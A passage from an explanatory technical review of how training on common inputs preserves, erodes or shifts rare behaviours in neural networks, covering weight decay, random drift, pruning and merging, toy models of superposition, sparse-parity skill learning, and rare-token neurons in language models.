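Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step to discourage large values. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed applying this shrinkage separately from the gradient update, which is now common practice. A weight with no gradient is then multiplied at each step by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. After T steps, the fraction left is

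(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλT)

If the step size times the decay setting (ηλ) is 0.0001, a weight keeps 99 percent of its value after 100 steps and 37 percent after 10,000. A short fine-tune with a step size of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1 would remove 0.1 percent of its value in 1,000 steps.

In the small model, 10,000 steps at the higher rate would reduce an unshared rare output, q + r, from 1.0 to 0.37. A rare output of a + r would fall only to about 0.7, because the common loss keeps a close to 0.5. Sharing protects part of the rare behavior, much as it protects genes that serve common functions. A private neuron would fade faster than a single weight because its reading and writing weights would both shrink to 0.37 of their original size, reducing its contribution to about 0.14 of its original value.

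Some released models contain weights that have decayed almost completely. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 291 repositories of openly available language models. In OLMoE, 251 input embedding rows had shrunk almost to zero, and none of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training text. All but one had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which matches the effect of weight decay alone over the model's training. Models that other developers fine-tuned or distilled from affected models inherited the damage.

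Some language models use one embedding table for both input and output. None of the 101 such models in the survey had near-zero rows for tokens that a user could enter, compared with 67 of the 190 models with separate tables. In a single table, the output gradient keeps a token's row at a normal size even if the token never appears as input.

Much less shrinkage can do harm if a model depends on the weights. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an existing model. They first tried to train only the rows of weights for the new tokens by setting the gradients of the old rows to zero. Weight decay still moved the old rows by about 4 percent in 8,000 steps. During this training, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 71.5 percent to 34.0 percent, not far above chance. They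 attributed the drop to weight decay and fixed the problem by restoring the old rows after every step.

Whether weight decay shrinks an unused weight also depends on the software. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) describes a setup that leaves a parameter unchanged on any step where it has no gradient. Decay may matter little in short runs, since forgetting hardly changed when Han, Song and Park turned it off.

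### Random drift

Training can also produce something closer to mutation accumulation in weights that common behavior does use. Each step uses a random sample of examples, so its update differs from the average. Even if the average update neither helps nor harms a rare behavior, these differences can add up and change the behavior.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an artificial grammar. Small transformers were trained on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules but could still interpret them in context. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

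Changing the step size affected the forgetting of production and interpretation differently. A steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηT, where η is the step size and T is the number of steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows as η√T. Cutting the step size to a third should therefore make a steady push take three times as long to move a weight the same distance, and random drift nine times as long. The model forgot production at the rate predicted for a steady push and interpretation at the rate predicted for random drift. Luo and colleagues then changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed, and interpretation still deteriorated on the same schedule. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the deterioration.

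They saw a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only around that step. If French text was added back to its training before then, the model recovered French immediately.

Evolution strategies resemble mutation more directly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes a version that makes variants of a language model by adding independent random noise to every weight, then scores each variant on a task. The noise in the better-scoring variants determines the next change to the model. Noise in an unused weight doesn't affect the scores, but in a small group of variants, chance correlations between the two still move the weight. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that total weight change in two models followed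 the pattern of a random walk. After 79 steps, it was 2,900 times as large in one model, and 5,200 times as large in the other, as under GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on number puzzles, using evolution strategies and GRPO separately. With evolution strategies, the model's HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10 percent from its best value and kept falling after the puzzle score had leveled off. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this experiment used a small training set, one model, one task and one test of old abilities, so the decline might reflect overfitting. It adds that researchers have not established that how far the weights move predicts forgetting.

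### Compression, merging and copying

Developers also change models without training them on examples. Compression often rounds weights to fewer digits, including weights that common inputs don't use. Raj and colleagues tested an 8-bit version of their model and found almost no average change across 32 pairs of benchmark results. But the 8-bit format can shift a weight by up to about 6 percent, and the benchmarks don't measure the effect in contexts they leave out. Pruning is riskier because it removes the weights that seem least important, and a circuit used only in emergencies will seem unimportant if the developer measures importance on common text.

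Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If a private weight is still 0.5 in both models, the average is also 0.5, but if it is 0.5 in one and zero in the other, the average is 0.25.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another's outputs. In the three-weight model, the common output does not depend on r, so a new student trained only on common outputs learns nothing about r. Retraining from scratch discards all the old weights, so the rare behavior returns only if the network learns it again from the new training data or if it follows from something else the network learns. By contrast, an organism inherits even the genes it never uses.

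### Selection among variants

Choosing among finished versions of a model involves no gradient. It changes a rare trait only to the extent that the trait varies together with the performance the developer observes. Breeders call this a correlated response. If the relationship is linear, the expected change in the rare trait is

(covariance of the rare trait and observed performance ÷ variance of observed performance) × S

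where S is how far the chosen variants exceed the average in observed performance. Breeders must also allow for traits that offspring inherit only in part, but a copied network keeps all its weights.

Suppose we make variants of the three-weight model by adding independent random amounts, of the same average size, to a, c and r. The covariance between the two outputs is then half the variance of the common output. Variants whose common output is 0.2 above the mean have a rare output that is, on average, 0.1 above its mean, which is the same change that gradient training produced. If the two outputs shared no weight, their covariance would be zero.

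Selecting among variants of a model can also affect circuits that gradient updates don't change. If some variants trained on better data, they may be better at both letters and emergencies, even if separate circuits handle the two. Choosing the best letter writer would then improve emergency conduct too. The two abilities could also be negatively correlated, for example if the best letter writers trained more on letters and less on first aid.

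A weak correlation provides little evidence about any one model. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 variants is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation with emergency conduct is 0.3 and emergency scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing that variant raises the expected emergency score by 1.87 × 0.3 × 5, or 2.8 points. The chosen variant still has about a 28 percent chance of handling emergencies worse than the average variant.

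### Four possible outcomes

Training on common inputs can preserve a rare behavior, weaken it, shift it in a desired direction, or shift it in an undesired one. The small model can produce all four outcomes. The decay row in the table assumes 10,000 steps with ηλ = 0.0001.

| Outcome | Rare output | Desired value | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | q + r, no decay | 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
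| Eroded | q + r, with decay | 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.37 |
| Carried along as desired | a + r, no decay | 1.2 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Dragged the wrong way | a + r, no decay | 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.1 |

The last two rows show the same change in the same weights. They differ only in the desired value, which the training doesn't use. Training on common contexts can therefore change a rare behavior without correcting it. Even when the change is in the right direction, it stops at 1.1, because the common loss has reached zero and doesn't measure the remaining error in the rare output.

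In real models, the same dataset can have opposite effects on an ability it doesn't target. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) reports that training on general chat lowered one small model's math test score by up to 16 points but raised another's.

Raj and colleagues found a clear case of dragging when they used reinforcement learning to improve their model's mathematics, science and instruction following. The rewards did not require answers in the language the user requested. On a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent. The model may still have read the passages well, since accuracy roughly doubled among its answers in the right script, but those answers were few and possibly unrepresentative.

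Correcting the rare behavior requires some training signal from the rare context. If the developer of the three-weight model adds examples with a rare target of 1.0 and keeps the common target at 1.2, training can fit both targets. Starting from the dragged state, r falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, and a and c change less. In a separate experiment, Raj and colleagues added a reward for answering in the requested language, and the model began doing so again.

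## Small networks trained on features and tasks of known frequency

The three-weight model had its shared weights built in. In a real network, training determines what is shared, and in a large one nobody has a full list of the features or knows how often each occurs. Some researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data, which lets them set the frequency of every feature or task and inspect every weight afterward.

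### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave small networks more features than they had room for. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is often zero, meaning absent, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the original:

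h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. The network reads a feature back along the same direction, adds a constant from b and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

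A feature can end up with a dimension of its own, share space with others or drop out. When five features of differing importance are always active and there are two dimensions, the two most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest. When features are usually absent, it represents more of them by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of the space as

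Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. The share is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each of two features that point in opposite directions, 2/5 for each of five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, and 0 for a dropped feature. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so they work like a budget.

To test how frequency affects the space a feature gets, the team started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5 percent of the time, and varied the frequency of one. The other features' directions moved away from it as it became more common, leaving it more space, and toward it as it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the network suddenly stopped representing it, and the remaining four features formed two opposite pairs.

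### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden number. Suppose a common feature c is active in half of all inputs and a rare feature r is active in 1 percent. They activate independently and are equally important. The table compares three ways to set their weights, with b at zero.

| Weight for c | Weight for r | Result | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
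| 1 | 0 | Rare feature dropped | 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0033 |
| 0 | 1 | Common feature dropped | 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.167 |
| 1 | −1 | Both share the dimension | 0.5 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0017 |

The 1/3 in the first two rows is the average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the third row, the hidden number is h = c − r, and the network outputs ReLU(h) for c and ReLU(−h) for r. Both outputs are exact when only one feature is active. If c is 0.8 and r is 0.6, then h is 0.2, so the network outputs 0.2 for c and 0 for r. Each output is off by 0.6, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average in the 0.5 percent of inputs where both features are active.

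Sharing is therefore half as costly as dropping the rare feature. The rare feature's own frequency plays no part in that comparison, because it multiplies both costs. What matters is how often the common feature is present to interfere, and how important each feature is. If the common feature is active with probability p, sharing is cheaper when

I_rare / I_common > p / (2 − p)

which is 1/3 in this example. If the common feature were always active, the rare one would have to be the more important of the two to keep its place.

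The pentagon behaves differently because neighboring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so each active feature produces a positive reading for its neighbors even when they are absent. This error affects the common features on nearly every input, while the benefit of keeping the rare feature shrinks as that feature becomes rarer.

A low average error can also hide poor performance in the rare context. In the two-feature example, the common feature is active in half of the inputs that contain the rare one, and it has the larger value in half of those. When it does, the network reads the rare feature as zero, so it misses a quarter of the rare feature's occurrences. If r stood for an emergency and c for routine office work, the misses would occur when someone reported the emergency in the middle of a routine request.

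A researcher using a linear probe, which estimates a feature as a weighted sum of activations, might conclude that the rare feature was absent, because the best linear estimate from h accounts for only 3 percent of the variation in r. The ReLU reading accounts for 75 percent. Shi and colleagues make the general point with two equally frequent features. However rare these features are, no linear reading can account for more than half the variation in either.

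### Shared space without shared updates

Training on the common feature can leave the rare feature's weight unchanged, even though the two features share their only dimension. Suppose the common weight has fallen to 0.9 and the developer trains only on inputs where r is absent. For c = 0.8, the hidden number is 0.72. The network's output for c is 0.9 × 0.72, or 0.648, and its output for r is ReLU(−0.72), which is 0. The output for c is too low, so training moves the common weight back toward 1. The output for r is already correct and stays at zero if the rare weight changes slightly, so the gradient for the rare weight is exactly zero.

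The network's reading of r when r appears alone doesn't change either. For r = 0.5 and c = 0, the hidden number is −0.5 and the reading is 0.5, whatever the common weight is. Only inputs that contain both features are affected. With c = 0.4 and r = 0.6, restoring the common weight from 0.9 to 1 lowers the reading of r from 0.24 to 0.20. So by the dot-product rule, two features can share the same space, and training on one can still happen without affecting the other in most situations.

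This protection depends on the directions being opposed. If four of the pentagon's five features were common and the fifth rare, training on the common four would shrink the fifth's direction. The rare feature's two neighbors would each produce a false reading of it, and training would reduce those readings by pushing the rare direction away from both neighbors. Together, the two pushes point straight back toward zero. A negative constant in b can limit the shrinkage by filtering out small false readings, but it also lowers the true ones.

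Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangement of features depends partly on which ones occur together. Features that rarely coincide tended to point in opposite directions, where ReLU removes the interference. Features that usually coincide tended to lie at right angles or, if there was too little room, close together. An emergency feature that almost never appears alongside routine ones would therefore be a good candidate for sharing a dimension with them while being protected from their gradients. But many language models use smoother activation functions that are not completely flat for negative inputs, so some gradient would get through. Weight decay would also shrink the rare feature's weight.

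### From storing features to computing with them

Later theory specifies more exactly when features share dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a version of the toy model by Scherlis and others in which the most important features get whole dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between can share. Sharing helps only if the ratio of a feature's average fourth power to the square of its average square exceeds 3. For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, that ratio is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes useful when the feature is active less than 60 percent of the time.

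Features can also overlap in neurons when a network has enough room for every feature. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and others showing that random starting weights can lead one neuron to respond to several features, and that some kinds of training preserve this overlap. A neuron that responds to both emergencies and spreadsheets therefore doesn't prove that the network lacked space.

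The toy model only stores features and reads them back. A circuit has to compute new ones, such as whether "someone has collapsed" and "this is happening now" are both true. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose proof Shi and colleagues summarize, showed that a network can compute far fewer features than it can represent. If only a few features are active at a time, the number a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width. But suppose a network design must be able to compute any ordered list of d such pairwise combinations by changing only its weights. The weights must then specify the list, which takes about d log d bits. A network with a few layers of width m has on the order of m² weights, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, d can't exceed roughly m²/log m.

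For a width of 1,000, that is on the order of 100,000 combinations, ignoring constant factors. The limit applies to a design that must handle every possible list, and a particular list may need fewer weights. Still, it suggests that a network can hold far fewer separate rare circuits than separate rare features.

Whether training finds circuits that share neurons efficiently depends on the loss, not only on the number of neurons. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and others (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixture of features in the target outputs, and the advantage vanished when they removed the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the task without this mixture. With squared error, the network handled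 half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, a network with the same number of neurons handled all of them. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tried to measure superposition in networks whose features were not specified in advance. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, then used how evenly total activation was spread among them to estimate how many neurons the network would need to avoid interference. In toy models, the estimate correlated with the known answer at 0.94. In compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it was no higher than the actual number of neurons, probably because the inputs activated most features most of the time. The measure weights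 each feature by its share of total activation, so it is least informative about rare features.

### Sparse parity and the order of learning

Other experiments give a network many small tasks and vary how often each one appears. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity task, the network must learn which few bits of a long string count and report their parity. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues combined many such tasks in one dataset. Each input starts with control bits, exactly one of which is on, and that bit determines which of the remaining bits count. For example, when control bit 2 is on, the correct answer might be the parity of the second and seventh remaining bits.

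The main experiment trained a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer on 500 subtasks, each depending on three of 100 bits. The frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^(−1.4), so the tenth most common subtask was about 25 times rarer than the first. The network's loss on any one subtask stayed flat for a while and then fell sharply. The network generally learned common subtasks first, and the time to learn one was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power −0.81. A subtask 100 times rarer than another would therefore take about 42 times as long to learn. The average loss fell smoothly because the sudden drops came at different times. Smaller networks and networks trained on less data learned fewer subtasks and mostly missed the rare ones.

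Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive this ordering from the gradient. Only examples that require a skill consistently push the weights toward it, so the average push is proportional to the skill's frequency. Learning time is therefore roughly the skill's difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. In their run with 64 parity tasks, frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80. With other random seeds or frequency assignments, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77.

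*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the settings of the Adam optimizer also affected how fast the loss fell on these tasks. The best settings gave rates between two predictions. One assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The other comes from a "Domino" model and matches the rate expected if the network learned skills one after another at a steady pace.

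The task's design automatically separates some of the weights that recognize each subtask. A subtask's control bit is zero in examples of every other subtask, so those examples produce no gradient for the weights that read it. Training on any subtask can still change the weights that read the remaining bits and those that produce the answer. Michaud and colleagues compared the gradients that different examples produced in a trained network and found them more similar within a subtask than between subtasks. This suggests some separation in the weights, but the result is an average and doesn't show that any subtask had weights of its own.

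### The conjecture that networks learn discrete skills

From these results, Michaud and colleagues conjectured that much of what large networks learn also comes in units, which they call quanta, that a network learns either completely or not at all. In their account, networks learn quanta roughly in order of usefulness. If the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss remaining after learning n quanta is proportional to n^(−α). Many sudden gains would then add up to the smooth improvement that developers see as models grow. With α = 0.4, as in the parity experiment, learning ten times as many quanta would cut the remaining loss to 40 percent of its previous value.

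The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. A few tokens improved suddenly at one size, but most improved at several, which would mean that each prediction draws on many quanta. They called the first pattern monogenic and the second polygenic, borrowing the terms from genetics. They also grouped 10,000 confidently predicted tokens by the similarity of their gradients, and many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The dot-product rule implies that training on one example from such a group would tend to help with the others. But they called discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and noted that a gradual process might explain the data more simply.

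Minniti and colleagues tested a related idea on a small transformer that turns numerals into English words. They calculated how much each training update helped or hurt each prediction, then tried to explain the pattern with units that either apply to a prediction or don't. Thirteen such units accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation on predictions held out from the fit, depending on the layer, compared with 75 to 79 percent for the same number of unrestricted patterns. Updates computed from the whole dataset made some predictions worse. This harm made up about a fifth of the total effect, and units that can only help cannot account for it.

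A skill can appear suddenly during training and still use the same weights as other skills, so discrete learning does not imply separate storage. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem* (2024) summarizes the conjecture as saying, in part, that skills are distinct and separate. Minniti and colleagues, however, state that several quanta may overlap in superposition or share parameters.

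### Rare skills built from common ones

The original parity subtasks do not depend on one another, but telling a user how to help someone who has collapsed depends on reading, medical knowledge and the ability to write instructions. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, added this kind of dependence by letting several control bits be on at once, so the network had to report the parity of all the bits that the active subtasks used. In their main experiment, each of four simple subtasks used four bits, so the composite of all four used 16.

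When the training data contained the simple subtasks and the composite in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite learned it, even though they saw five times as many composite examples. The subtasks probably help because a network can compute the four simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a four-bit one. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one, but 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also succeeded, so passing results from one hidden layer to the next can't fully explain the benefit.

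A rare behavior built in this way would be nested, like the functions in the Avida experiment. Training on the simple subtasks would maintain the parts they share with the composite task, but not the weights that combine those parts.

How often a composite task appears can affect whether a network builds it from simpler parts. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the "child" task used the result of the "parent" task. When the child was 1.1 times as frequent as the parent, none of 96 children were learned before their parents. When it was twice as frequent, seven were, and at five times as frequent, 73 were. This suggests that a network often learns a frequent skill directly but learns a less common skill after the one it builds on. Rare skills would then be more likely to share components with other skills. However, the experiment measured only the order of learning,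 and a network that learned the parent first may not have reused it for the child.

### Removing one skill and keeping another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also tested whether unrelated skills end up in separate neurons. They trained networks on two families of tasks, A and B. Each family had three simple subtasks and their composite, and used different control and input bits from the other. They aimed to remove the networks' ability to do composite B while keeping their ability to do composite A.

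The researchers removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the loss on composite A changed. They then pruned neurons permanently, starting with those whose removal had changed the loss least. Performance on A soon fell, so they retrained the pruned networks on A for 1,000 steps. A network can't learn the composite from scratch in that time, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

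The researchers pruned the networks as far as they could while still recovering 98 percent accuracy on A. In many networks, they could also recover some performance on B after this pruning, so the remaining neurons, which were those that mattered most to A, evidently helped with B too. In the networks whose scores the study shows, some neurons mattered to most of the subtasks in both families.

The tasks didn't require this overlap, and it varied widely among networks trained on the same kind of data. Pruning for A permanently removed B in some networks, while the two remained entangled in others. The random seed, which sets the starting weights, had a large influence, so how often two tasks occur doesn't by itself predict whether a particular network stores them together. The experiment didn't compare a rare family with a common one. The researchers acknowledge that their pruning method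 was simple and that a better one might separate the tasks. A and B could also have used different directions within the same neurons.

A different kind of training did produce a clean separation. The researchers trained the networks further on composite A alone and added a group-sparsity penalty:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains the weights into and out of one neuron, together with its constant. The penalty favors using few neurons. It is 1 for one neuron whose weights have a combined length of 1, but 2 for four neurons whose weights have a combined length of 0.5 each. Ordinary weight decay would be the same in both cases, because it depends on the sum of squared weights, which is 1 in each. The penalty also keeps pushing a neuron's weights toward zero with the same strength as they get smaller, whereas the push from weight decay fades.

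After 10,000 steps with the penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing A, but they could not recover B at any level of pruning. So the penalty separated the skills by destroying B, which was missing from the training data. A developer who used the penalty while training only on common inputs would risk destroying any circuit used only on rare inputs. Keeping both skills but storing them separately requires examples of both, an approach other researchers have tried in larger models.

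### Pruning a language model for Python

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark then tried to narrow Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to predicting Python code. Removing even relatively few of the neurons that seemed least important for Python quickly raised the loss. Training with the group-sparsity penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. Pruning first and then retraining on Python was more efficient, and it took less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model.

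Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also removed parts at random for comparison. The randomly pruned models did worse at first than those pruned by importance, but retraining closed the gap. With half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions removed, the model pruned by importance took 5,365 steps to match the original's loss of about 1.3. The randomly pruned model had reached 1.301 after the same number of steps. They conclude that the model doesn't seem to have distinct sets of Python and non-Python neurons, at least none that their importance scores could identify.

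The importance scores were unreliable for part of the network because they were estimated from the gradient, not measured by removing each part. In a check on one batch of code, the logarithms of the estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so pruning those dimensions by importance was close to pruning them at random. Thousands of steps of retraining also give a model time to rebuild what it lost. Han and colleagues measured the damage without retraining, so their finding that different domains rely on largely different neurons is compatible with this result. Because the narrowed models were tested only on Python, the experiment can't show whether pruning removed their other abilities or left them in the remaining neurons.

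## Rare words, memorized text and seldom-stated facts in language models

Language models learn from ordinary writing, in which nobody controls how often each skill occurs. Researchers can still study frequency in these models by counting words in the training text, finding passages that the model has memorized, and estimating how often a fact appeared in training.

### Neurons with the most influence on rare words

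Liu and colleagues looked for neurons with an unusually large effect on rare tokens, defined as those below the 15th frequency percentile. They studied the last MLP block of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They fixed each neuron in turn at its average activation and measured how much the loss on a sample of web text rose or fell. Because no layers follow this block, the rest of the network could do little to compensate.

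They then ranked the neurons by influence. For common tokens, influence fell smoothly with rank, following a power law. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, ran a similar analysis and found an exponent of 1.84, so the neuron ranked 20th has about 28 percent of the influence of the one ranked 10th. For rare tokens, about 1 percent of the neurons had more influence than the power law predicts. Liu and colleagues call this group a plateau and the neurons in it rare-token neurons. Below the plateau, influence followed a power law again, and most of the remaining neurons had almost no effect.

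The plateau develops during training. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, tracked Pythia-410M through its training. At first the top of the ranking fitted the power law, and then the leading neurons gradually rose above it. By the end, the plateau held 1.7 percent of the layer's neurons, or about 70 of 4,096. Some of these neurons made rare tokens more likely and others made them less likely. Both papers set the cutoff for rare tokens at the 50th percentile.

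### Specialization without a module

A module for rare tokens would be a group of neurons that work closely together, with attention heads reserved for supplying them with information. But the rare-token neurons are only slightly coordinated. Liu and colleagues counted how many independent patterns account for 95 percent of the variation in a group's activity. If the neurons rose and fell as a unit, one pattern would be enough. For rare-token neurons, the number of patterns was 72 to 81 percent of the number of neurons, depending on the model, compared with 82 to 90 percent for random neurons. The appendix to the earlier paper also suggests weak coordination. In five models, the average correlation between two neurons that boost rare tokens was between 0.004 and 0.036, and in GPT-2 Large, random pairs were more strongly correlated than pairs of boosting neurons.

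The evidence on whether rare-token neurons form clusters is mixed. A cluster here is a group of neurons whose activity is more closely related to each other's than to that of other neurons. On a standard clustering score, rare-token neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 in five models, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for random neurons. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the neurons don't form clusters. But rare-token neurons scored higher in all five, which is consistent with weak clustering. Liu used a score that handles positive and negative correlations separately and found values of 0.03 to 0.11, about the same as for random neurons.

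Neither paper found attention heads reserved for rare tokens. In Liu's experiment, switching off the single head with the largest effect on the plateau neurons reduced their activity by about 8 percent, while switching off a random head reduced it by about 7 percent. Switching off all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42 to 45 percent. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

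These neurons therefore have a specialized effect on the prediction, but their input comes through the same attention heads as everything else. Training on common text could change that input even if the neurons' own weights stayed the same.

The rankings also don't show that these neurons serve rare tokens alone. The curves for rare and common tokens have different shapes, but the same neurons could be at the top of both. A neuron that makes very common words more likely would have a large effect on rare words without storing anything about them. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes neurons like this in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small, including five that are usually active together and make words such as "the" and "and" more likely. Balogh also applied a standard method for finding neurons that store facts to 20 factual prompts. The method selected many of the same neurons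 for nearly every prompt. Disabling the 20 top-ranked neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, the opposite of what one would expect if they stored the fact.

All these models are small and old by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion weights. The last MLP block makes only the final adjustments to a prediction, so the components that detect when a rare word fits may be in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues also excluded the very rarest tokens, which are the closest to situations that almost never occurred in training.

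### Using a common skill on rare words

Rare words can also appear in routine tasks, such as copying a name from earlier in a document. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the copying circuit depends on how common the words are. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The correct continuation was the sixth word.

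The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text. For each band, they removed connections between components one at a time, as long as the output barely changed, and treated what remained as the circuit. For a fifth condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran each condition three times in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

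Most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency bands came from the search procedure. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366, but separate runs on the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Circuits for rarer words were also somewhat larger in that model.

The connections found for only one band also helped with the others. When the team added them to the connections that all conditions shared, accuracy on other bands rose 81 to 97 percent as much as accuracy on the band they came from. Internal activity was also interchangeable between bands in the four larger models. When the team replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from a prompt in another band, the model gave the second prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Bayat Makou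 and colleagues call the apparent difference between circuits "phantom specialization". Their circuits consist of connections between components, so the method could miss separate features within a component.

Word frequency did affect how early the model's prediction reached its final form. The researchers read off a provisional prediction after each layer and found that it became final 61 to 72 percent of the way through the network for common words and 78 to 90 percent for rare ones. Rare words seem to use the same copying circuit as common words but depend more on late layers.

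To check that their method could detect separate circuits, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to give a token's partner from a fixed table it had to memorize. Seven models learned both rules. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads in the last three of the four layers harmed copying but not recall of the table, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers harmed recall but not copying. In these six models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from repeated runs on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

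The two rules were equally common in training, so rarity can't explain why the models stored them separately. The rules differed in the kind of computation they required. Copying is one procedure that works for any word, whereas a memorized table needs a separate entry for each token.

### Why memorized text looks flat on average

Large language models also memorize long passages of their training text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights involved in this memorization in OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model whose training text is public. They used curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. At a low point of the loss, moving the weights a small distance t in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½ht².

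Researchers already knew that the loss on an individual memorized example tends to have high curvature. It rises steeply because small changes to certain weights are enough to break word-for-word recall. The sensitive directions differ between passages, so curvature averaged over many passages looks different from the curvature for a single one.

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each with its own direction in the weights. The curvature along each of these directions is 50 for its own passage and zero for the other 999. The model also has one shared direction, perhaps for basic grammar, with a curvature of 1 for every passage. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature is 50/1,000, or 0.05, along each passage's own direction and still 1 along the shared one. A passage's own direction therefore has 50 times the curvature of the shared direction for that passage, but only one-twentieth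 of it on average.

### Ranking directions by how consistently the data use them

The full curvature of a model this size is too expensive to calculate. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each position they recorded the vector a entering the matrix and the gradient g, which lists how fast the loss changes as each of the matrix's outputs changes. They then averaged the products of the entries:

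A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

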